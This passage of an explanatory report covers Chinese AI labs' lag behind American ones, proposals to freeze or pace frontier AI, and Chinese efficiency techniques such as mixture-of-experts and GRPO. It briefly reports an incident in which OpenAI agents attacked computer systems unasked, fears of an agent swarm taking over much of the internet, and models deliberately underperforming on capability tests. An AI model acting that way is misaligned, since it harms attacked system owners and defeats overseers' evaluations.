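# How Chinese AI labs follow the American frontier, and whether they would catch up if it were frozen

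## The labs, the American lead and the proposals to halt the frontier

The most capable AI models come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are fast followers, which reach similar capabilities some months later, at lower cost and with much less computing power. During 2026 more people inside the American companies came to think that the leaders may have to slow down, and some researchers outside them want to halt progress at the frontier altogether. If the most capable AI stopped improving, would the Chinese labs catch up, and would that prospect leave China with little to lose from a stop, or even make a stop attractive to it?

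### What goes into a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, using a very long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, the network processes trillions of words and predicts each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the predictions more accurate. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers. The developer also has it attempt mathematics problems or programming tasks many times, and reinforces whatever led to answers that pass a check. A developer can take some of its training material from the outputs of a stronger model, a shortcut known as distillation.

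Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. A model that uses 40 billion parameters on each token and is pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in early 2025.

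A lab needs chips before and after the final training run, as well as during it. Before the run, researchers try out many smaller variations to learn which data, designs and settings work, and the computing power this takes is called experiment compute. Their findings raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability a lab gets per unit of training compute. After the run, the lab needs inference compute to operate the finished model for customers and its own staff. Training and inference overlap, because a model that practises on mathematics problems during training has to write out its attempts, which is inference.

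Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. People with enough chips can then run the model, alter it and train it further, and the developer cannot take it back. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The best American ones are closed, and customers can use them only through servers the developer controls.

### The Chinese labs and the American advantage

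DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. DeepSeek-R1 brought these labs to wide attention in the West in January 2025. The open-weight model reasoned in writing before it answered, a technique OpenAI had brought to market only months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with its weights in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

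The Americans' main advantage is hardware. Anthropic, which wants the US government to protect that advantage, calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". US export controls bar companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to Chinese buyers without a licence. Chinese labs still have a substantial number of chips, but the controls leave them with fewer and weaker ones than their American rivals have.

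### Where the talk of a freeze comes from

Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023. The present debate took shape in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation also written as a scenario. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and put off superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Training stops while the governments negotiate. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it resumes under a rule that every frontier company must publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. Dozens of companies around the world then catch up. The plan's rules are thus designed to bring about parity between Chinese and American labs. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

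Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary, but it does not ask for a pause. The first 1,171 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By 2 August the count had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies (TheZvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

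In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over much of the internet. Amodei proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei argues that an extra year or two would now be worth having because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong.

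Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf was more sceptical, asking whether the industry should police itself at all and pointing out that the company calling for a slower race was leading it.

Amodei says in the essay that training and technical progress would continue under pacing, so it is not a freeze. He also promises that the United States would lose none of its lead. Amodei (2026) is blunter in the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. He wants talks with China on safety alongside continued export controls. In December, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable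 global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if Amodei doubts that anyone can meet the condition.

People use "pacing" for two quite different ideas. Amodei wants to slow down while staying ahead. Plan A would give up the American lead in exchange for a deal. So would the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. They list the loss of the American technological lead among their proposal's drawbacks.

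### Four ways to hold the frontier still

The frontier is the highest AI capability that exists at a given date. It is frozen when an agreement or law stops the most capable AI from becoming more capable. Freezing is the extreme case of pacing, with the speed of progress set to zero.

For a freeze, the frontier has to include unreleased models, because a rule that held back only public releases would let companies keep improving their models in-house. *America First*, a newsletter essay written after the employees' letter, presents this as an advantage, arguing that American labs could keep their lead if they jointly slowed public releases while continuing their internal work. That might be a sensible policy, but the frontier would still be advancing out of public view.

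A freeze also applies only to the frontier. Whether labs behind it may keep improving their models depends on what the law limits, and the proposals differ a good deal on this.

| Limit | Whom it binds | Existing models and their use | Research on algorithms | New training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute per training run | Every developer in the participating countries | Free | Free | Free below the compute ceiling |
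| Cap on capability | In practice, developers at or near the ceiling | Free below the ceiling | Free | Free up to the ceiling |
| Halt on frontier training and on research into better algorithms | Every developer in the participating countries | Free in some versions, restricted in others | Forbidden where it would advance the frontier | Small runs only |
| Slowdown by the United States alone | American companies | Free | Free in China; in the US it depends on the rule | Free in China, restricted in the US |

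A training cap is the easiest of these proposals to write down. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of what they estimate went into DeepSeek-R1, so DeepSeek could not lawfully repeat that training run. The cap would apply equally to everyone, but companies would keep the models they had already trained, including those far above the limit. A follower would then have to match the leader's existing models with smaller training runs than the leader used.

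A cap on the size of training runs would not freeze the frontier permanently on its own either. Algorithms and data improve, so a run of a fixed size yields a better model each year, and Scher and colleagues expect models at their threshold to become more capable, "potentially much more", before any agreement takes effect. The frontier would advance again once somebody trained a model more capable than today's best within the cap. A related idea is to limit the total supply of chips while research continues. One contributor to the scenario preferred this in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, and guessed that it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

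A capability cap limits how capable a lab's models may become. A lab at the ceiling must stop, while a lab well below it may train, experiment and copy freely until it reaches the ceiling. In theory, this is the most favorable arrangement for a follower. Plan A uses a version of this cap in the 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a moving ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time.

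Measuring compliance is difficult because a compute cap needs a meter on the chips and a capability cap needs an agreed test. For the test, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI fits statistically to many benchmarks, with some private tests added so that companies cannot prepare for them. A company might still train a model to do badly on purpose. Auditors could check for this by giving the model extra training on the tested skills and seeing whether its score jumps, and the AI Futures Project thinks they could probably detect it.

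The full agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is much stricter than its compute ceiling alone. Because better algorithms would make the ceiling less effective, the agreement would also ban research that advances frontier AI, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers as well as chip inspections. People could still use current AI. For Chinese labs, the research ban matters at least as much as the ceiling, because they have been using ingenuity in place of chips. As written, such a halt could preserve much of whatever gap existed when it began, although distillation in small training runs might narrow it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Halt" that covers the deployment of frontier systems as well as their development. That would stop the leader from using its best models and the follower from learning from their answers.

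The effect of a slowdown on Chinese labs also depends on whether research results are shared. Plan A aims to slow algorithmic progress but makes the ideas public, which helps whoever is behind. One critic who commented on the announcement wanted advances kept secret, with security clearances for researchers and penalties for spreading results. Chinese officials would be present in American labs, and Americans in Chinese ones. Both approaches would count as a slowdown, but under the critic's version Chinese labs would gain far less from discoveries made elsewhere, unless the officials passed them on.

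The United States could slow down alone without a treaty, and the AI Futures Project lists several ways to do it. The bluntest would make American companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still stockpile training data before the rule took effect, and human engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run. A milder rule would reserve, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research with published results. Another would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious would have outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running, and would cap that risk.

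None of this binds Chinese labs. An American halt would still slow them if their progress depends on American progress, because they would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to copy. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that China, which is some four to eight months behind, would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Scher and colleagues estimate only around six months. After that, Chinese labs would be advancing the frontier, unless China had also chosen to stop or the United States had resumed.

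*America First* goes further, suggesting that, because of the same dependence, slowing the American labs might slow everybody. People who worry about China overtaking a paused America often also believe that Chinese labs advance by borrowing from American models. If the labs do advance that way, there is less reason to worry about China overtaking. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, based mostly on "a few interesting tweets", and proposes measuring how much of each Chinese release derives from American models.

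### The claim about China

The belief that a halt would suit China comes from the people recommending one. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write parts of Plan A, the AI Futures Project thinks Beijing might accept the plan because Chinese leaders share American worries about the speed of AI and are losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". This is an American guess about Chinese interests, offered in support of a plan that needs Chinese consent, which is reason enough to examine it closely.

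The argument behind it runs as follows:

1. Chinese labs stay close behind at low cost because they learn from the American leaders, through their models and their methods.
2. If an agreement stops the leaders, the target stands still, and labs that are still allowed to advance will reach it. This assumes that they can cover the last stretch when nobody ahead of them is producing anything new to learn from.
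3. A stop therefore takes little from China that it would otherwise have had, and may bring it a parity that it could not win in an open race.

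## How far behind Chinese models are

The argument that a halt would suit China assumes that Chinese labs are close behind American ones. Estimates of the gap from 2026 range from six weeks to most of a year. Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed". Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

### Looking back and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, and the forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that people typically use "the gap" to mean the backward-looking lag, which they can measure from past release dates. The forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, talent and much else.

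The two are equal only if the follower covers the distance as fast as the leader did. Suppose the leader is 7 points ahead on a capability scale.

- Backward-looking lag = distance ÷ the leader's past speed. At 20 points a year, those 7 points took the leader about four months.
- Forward-looking lag = distance ÷ the follower's future speed. At 10 points a year, the follower needs more than eight months.

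The AI Futures Project expects that if American AI development halted, China would need longer to catch up than the number of months it is now behind. Most of the available figures measure the current lag, not how long China would take to catch up after a freeze.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Expressing the gap in months first requires scoring the models on one scale. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. Each benchmark helps compare models only for a while, because early models score near zero and before long every new model scores near 100%. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, so two models may have few in common.

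The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* depends on three numbers: the model's capability C_m, and the benchmark's difficulty D_b and slope α_b.

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b × (C_m − D_b) is 2, the score is 88%, and if it is −2, the score is 12%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar strength very well, but only within a narrow range of capability.

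Epoch knows the scores and estimates the other three numbers with a program that adjusts them for all models and benchmarks together until the formula reproduces the real scores as closely as possible. This means nobody has to choose by hand how much each benchmark counts. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale, provided that results from other models link their tests. For the paper, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

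Only differences between scores on the scale are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of released models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to nearly four weeks of progress.

A single score simplifies a model's capability, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Several of Anthropic's models do worse on a visual benchmark than their overall scores predict, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on a programming one. Google's models tend to show the opposite pattern. The scores are also imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in the spring of 2026, with an error range from 148 to 159, so a lead of a point or two, or a month or two, may be noise.

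### What the estimates compare

Epoch AI used the ECI to compare the best Chinese model with the best American one for each day from 2023 to the end of 2025. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI (2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons largely overlap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives figures for individual skills.

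The US and British governments also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured models' skill at cyberattacks. Raschka provides the most recent figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counting the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores in data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

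| Source | Period or date | Models | Measure | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese against best American | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight against best closed | ECI | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models | Nine benchmarks, some not public | About 8 months |
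| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models | A similar set of benchmarks | About 6 months; 4 in cybersecurity |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | Cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models | A version of the ECI for cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against closed models | Artificial Analysis scores | 93 days |

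All of these figures count from the date a company released or announced a model, so they leave out anything the companies had not yet made public.

Most of the drop in Epoch's estimate of the lag, from seven months to four in 2026, may come from its rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. In the 2026 analysis, Epoch refitted the index many times on randomly resampled scores. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open one came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. That rule is generous, and requiring a strictly higher score would have raised the average lag to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

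The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. It drops when a Chinese lab releases a strong model, then grows by a day every day until the next such release. Alibaba reached 145 points in July 2025, and no Chinese lab got meaningfully beyond that for the rest of the year. By December, Chinese labs had still not passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

### Kimi K3, one model with many lags

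Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Fortune (2026) called it a "Mythos-level model", after Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to a limited group of partners in April.

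Scaling01 worked out K3's lag in several ways within about a day of the launch. K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of benchmarks with weights chosen by Artificial Analysis. Interpolating between the two models gives a lag of 1.5 months. Smooth trend lines through each country's best models give 2.9 months.

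Scaling01 does not trust this index as a measure of general ability, because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of it. K3 looked weaker in Epoch's first results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months old. Scaling01 combined such results into a preliminary, unofficial ECI score of 155.5. That puts K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, from February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

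Even this range is too narrow, because it doesn't include the uncertainty in K3's score. Scaling01's 90% interval for that score is 153.9 to 158.2. With a score at the top of the interval, K3 would be roughly level with GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old. With one at the bottom, it would be level with OpenAI's models of December 2025, a lag of seven months.

scaling01 estimated the forward-looking lag by projecting when a Chinese model would reach the level of Mythos Preview. Epoch had no score for Mythos, so scaling01 derived a score of 161 from Anthropic's own version of the index. If Moonshot keeps to its past trend of 13.8 points a year, it would reach that score around 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic launched Mythos. Z.ai's trend gives a lag of 8.8 months, and a trend through the best Chinese models from all labs gives 11 months.

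These figures count from Mythos in April, though, not from K3's release in July. When K3 came out, about five months remained on Moonshot's trend and nearly eight on the national trend. Strictly speaking, those remaining months are the forward-looking lags as of July.

K3 was well behind Mythos in cybersecurity, the area where Mythos had caused the most alarm. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, a model has to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and K3 in none. In the second, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and it was clearly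 better than GLM-5.2, the previous month's best open-weight model.

### Why the answers differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag depends heavily on who picks the benchmarks. DeepSeek put it at three to six months. CAISI found that the model was about as good as American models two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. On CAISI's own benchmarks, which it had fixed before seeing any results, the model was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

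The individual scores in CAISI's evaluation explain much of this. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97% on a competition mathematics test, against 100% for GPT-5.5, and 90% against 96% on a set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it got 44% against 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that are mostly not public, it got 46% against 79%. The gap looks closed only on the tests that every good model has nearly solved. CAISI also gave cybersecurity and abstract reasoning as much weight as mathematics, which raises its estimate of the gap.

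Developers can train a model towards public tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The company placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but in CAISI's measurements on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

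Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3 did very well on one private test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks it a close second to Claude Fable 5 on realistic office tasks that no developer had seen. Chinese models seem nearer the frontier in some kinds of work than in others.

Tests also go out of date, so a follower can catch up on the old ones while the leader pulls ahead elsewhere. The research firm SemiAnalysis compares the models of each era on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught up with GPT-4o in December 2024. But by then OpenAI had moved on to o1, which reasoned at length before answering and scored about ten points higher than DeepSeek V3 on the ECI.

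Unreleased models are the hardest problem in measuring the gap. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, or perhaps an earlier version of it, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. The public got a model of about the same level, Claude Fable 5, only in June. Counting from February instead of June adds three and a half months to any Chinese lag behind that level. Epoch AI leaves out models that lack enough public results, and gives this as one reason its figures may understate the gap. Politics can also delay public release. According to Fortune, the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Scaling01 suspects that more thorough safety testing at American labs hides another month or so of the gap.

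Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so only the difference between the two countries' release delays should be added to the lag, and outsiders don't know that difference. Scaling01 thought in July that nobody would be talking about catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had released their next models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. That was wrong on at least one index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched the model in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, compared with 53 each for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

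A model can score higher by writing more before it answers. K3 averaged nearly an hour per task on the office test and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. In *On Kimi K3*, TheZvi describes it as slow and heavy in its token use, and argues that it performs in practice about as well as one would expect for its size. If scores were adjusted for speed, K3 would be further behind. But Chinese models are sometimes cheaper to run. In UK AISI's network attack test, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every model had the same token limit, so the gap might have been smaller if they had been compared at equal cost.

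### Whether the lag is shrinking

In the post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin, the founder of an AI company, extended the trend of the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis index until it reached zero on that date. When the day came, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. Scaling01's trend lines show how much such forecasts depend on the index. They have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI.

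The gap clearly narrowed early on. Chinese labs first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released it, and according to the LessWrong analysis, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the launch of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The American lead has gone up and down since then. On the ECI, the best released American model was about 2 points ahead of the best Chinese one in late July 2025, nearly 9 that December, and 4 to 5 when K3 appeared.

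Several series seem to show the lag falling in 2026, but none is conclusive. UK AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, but Epoch, using different tests, got 6–7 months in October. CAISI's estimate fell from 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 6 months for GLM-5.2, but the second evaluation left out the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek had done badly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models probably explain most of the increase, though Artificial Analysis also revises its index from time to time.

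The lag in months has probably been roughly steady since early 2025, with large swings around each release. Even with a steady lag, the gap in points can grow if the leaders speed up. A seven-month lag equals about 8 points at the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year, but nearly 15 at 25 points a year, which is scaling01's trend for Anthropic with Mythos included.

A company choosing a model for office work or programming can use the Artificial Analysis figures, which put the best Chinese models one and a half to three months behind. For general capability, six to eight months is a better guide, since Epoch's stricter rule and CAISI's partly private tests both support it. Network defenders have about four to seven months before anyone can download a model with abilities like those of today's best closed models. UK AISI warns that this estimate may not hold for the unusually large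 jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

A forecast of how long Chinese labs would take to catch up after a freeze should account for whatever American companies have not released. The closest to this is scaling01's estimate that Chinese labs would match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its launch. It assumes that they keep improving as fast as they did while the frontier was moving.

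## Training strong models with less compute

Chinese labs could keep their pace during a freeze more easily if their progress came mainly from their own engineering. DeepSeek and Moonshot make much of that engineering public by publishing long technical reports along with their models' weights. Some of the techniques reduce the arithmetic needed to train a model, while others mainly make the finished model cheaper to run.

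### Using part of the network for each token

A language model consists of dozens of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and these networks hold most of the parameters. In a conventional, or dense, model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores.

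DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, chooses eight of 256 experts in a layer for each token. As *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes, the model has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active, meaning that they take part in processing any one token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about

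6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The figure would be 18 times as high if all 671 billion parameters were active, but that overstates the saving, because a dense model needs fewer parameters to reach the same quality. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024, is a fairer comparison. As Willison notes in *deepseek v3*, Meta used 30.8 million GPU hours to train it, 11 times DeepSeek's 2.8 million, on about the same amount of text. Llama also has 11 times as many active parameters, so MoE could explain nearly all of the difference.

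The technique has drawbacks. All 671 billion parameters must be held in memory, and tokens must move between the chips that hold different experts. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers used to discourage this with a penalty in the training objective, which can make the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with a small adjustment to each expert's score, raising it when the expert gets too few tokens and lowering it when the expert gets too many. For the later V4 models, DeepSeek also wrote software that moves data for one group of experts while another group is computing. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this made the models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use, and DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

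### Remembering a long text in less memory

In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. To produce the next token, it compares the newest query with the keys of all earlier tokens and mixes their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The chips keep the old keys and values in memory, in a store called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text and limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

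Standard attention has many "heads" working in parallel and caches separate keys and values for each. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead caches one short vector per token, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values for every head. This shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%. The smaller cache mostly helps when running the model, but it also helps in reinforcement learning, which relies heavily on inference.

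With MLA, the model still compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced in 2025 with an experimental version of V3.2, avoids most of these comparisons. A small network that needs little compute first ranks the earlier tokens, and the model then runs the full attention calculation on only the highest-ranked ones. Z.ai has also adopted the method, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a US House committee in April.

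For V4, DeepSeek merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one before the ranking. Other layers merge far more tokens at a time and then attend to all the merged entries. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed because they usually matter most. At a length of one million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per new token and 10% of its cache, even though V4 Pro has more active parameters.

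Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention instead replaces the growing cache in three of every four layers with a fixed-size memory, which the model updates as it processes text. A fixed memory loses detail, so every fourth layer still uses a form of MLA. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that in an experimental model from 2025, this design cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times as fast at a million tokens. The savings are much smaller for short texts.

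### Fewer bits for each number

Most labs used to train models with 16-bit numbers. For V3, DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format that takes half the memory and lets a chip do up to twice as many operations per second. But an 8-bit format has few values, so when numbers share a scale, one very large number can cause much smaller ones to be rounded to zero. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, DeepSeek reduced rounding errors by giving each small block of numbers its own scale and adding up intermediate results in 32 bits. It kept the parts most sensitive to rounding, such as attention and the router, in higher precision. In DeepSeek's trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

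FP8 probably sped up V3's training as a whole by far less than twofold. DeepSeek's FLOP and GPU hours imply about 330 trillion operations per second per chip. The same calculation gives almost exactly the same rate for Llama, which Meta trained with 16-bit numbers. FP8 may only have made up for the time that V3's chips lost exchanging data. Low precision also doesn't reduce the number of operations, so a training cap that counts FLOP would count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, unless the rule adjusted for precision.

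Labs also use quantization, which means storing a model's weights in fewer bits. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run on 4-bit integers (INT4), and it stores most of Kimi K3 in a 4-bit floating-point format. During K3's post-training, Moonshot simulated the rounding to 4 bits so that the model would adapt to it. Tencent Technology (2026) calculates that K3's weights would take up 5.56 terabytes in 16 bits. In 4 bits they take up little more than a quarter of that. The gain in speed is smaller because only 47% of the parameters active for a given token are in the 4-bit format, as Applied Compute found when training K3 further. DeepSeek also uses 4-bit weights for V4's experts, but notes that current chips calculate no faster with them than with 8-bit weights. According to Chan, some researchers have found that extremely low precision makes Alibaba's Qwen models worse.

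### Practising without a second network

Reinforcement learning makes a model's better-than-expected answers more likely, which requires an estimate of how well the model will do. In PPO, the standard method, a second network called a value model provides this estimate. It is typically about as large as the main model, and the lab has to train both together.

DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does away with the value model. The model answers the same question several times, and the program compares each answer's score *r* with those of the group:

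advantage = (r − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6 and becomes less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

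With GRPO, a lab trains one large network instead of two. The overall saving depends on the task, because the model still has to generate all the answers, which takes a large share of the compute when the reasoning is long. DeepSeek still used GRPO for V4. It trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Moonshot did much the same for K3, with nine specialists.

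### Getting more out of each training step

An optimizer determines how far to move each parameter after a batch of text. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the step for every parameter separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters at once. A few directions tend to dominate the raw update to a matrix, and Muon evens out their sizes so that the model also learns from the weaker ones. It replaces the update M = UΣVᵀ with approximately UVᵀ, dropping the sizes in Σ and keeping the directions.

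Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the Muon optimizer in a blog post in 2024. Moonshot adapted it to large language models and in 2025 reported matching AdamW's results with about 52% of the training compute. Among these techniques, Muon is probably the most direct saving in FLOP after MoE. At larger scale, training with Muon sometimes became unstable as attention scores grew too large. For Kimi K2, Moonshot added QK-Clip, which shrinks the parameters that produce those scores when they grow too large.

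Moonshot said it used Muon because of a shortage of data, not chips. *Kimi K2* (2025) explains that high-quality human text is running short, so models have to learn more from each token. DeepSeek then used Muon for most of V4. It didn't need QK-Clip, because V4's design keeps the attention scores under control in another way.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

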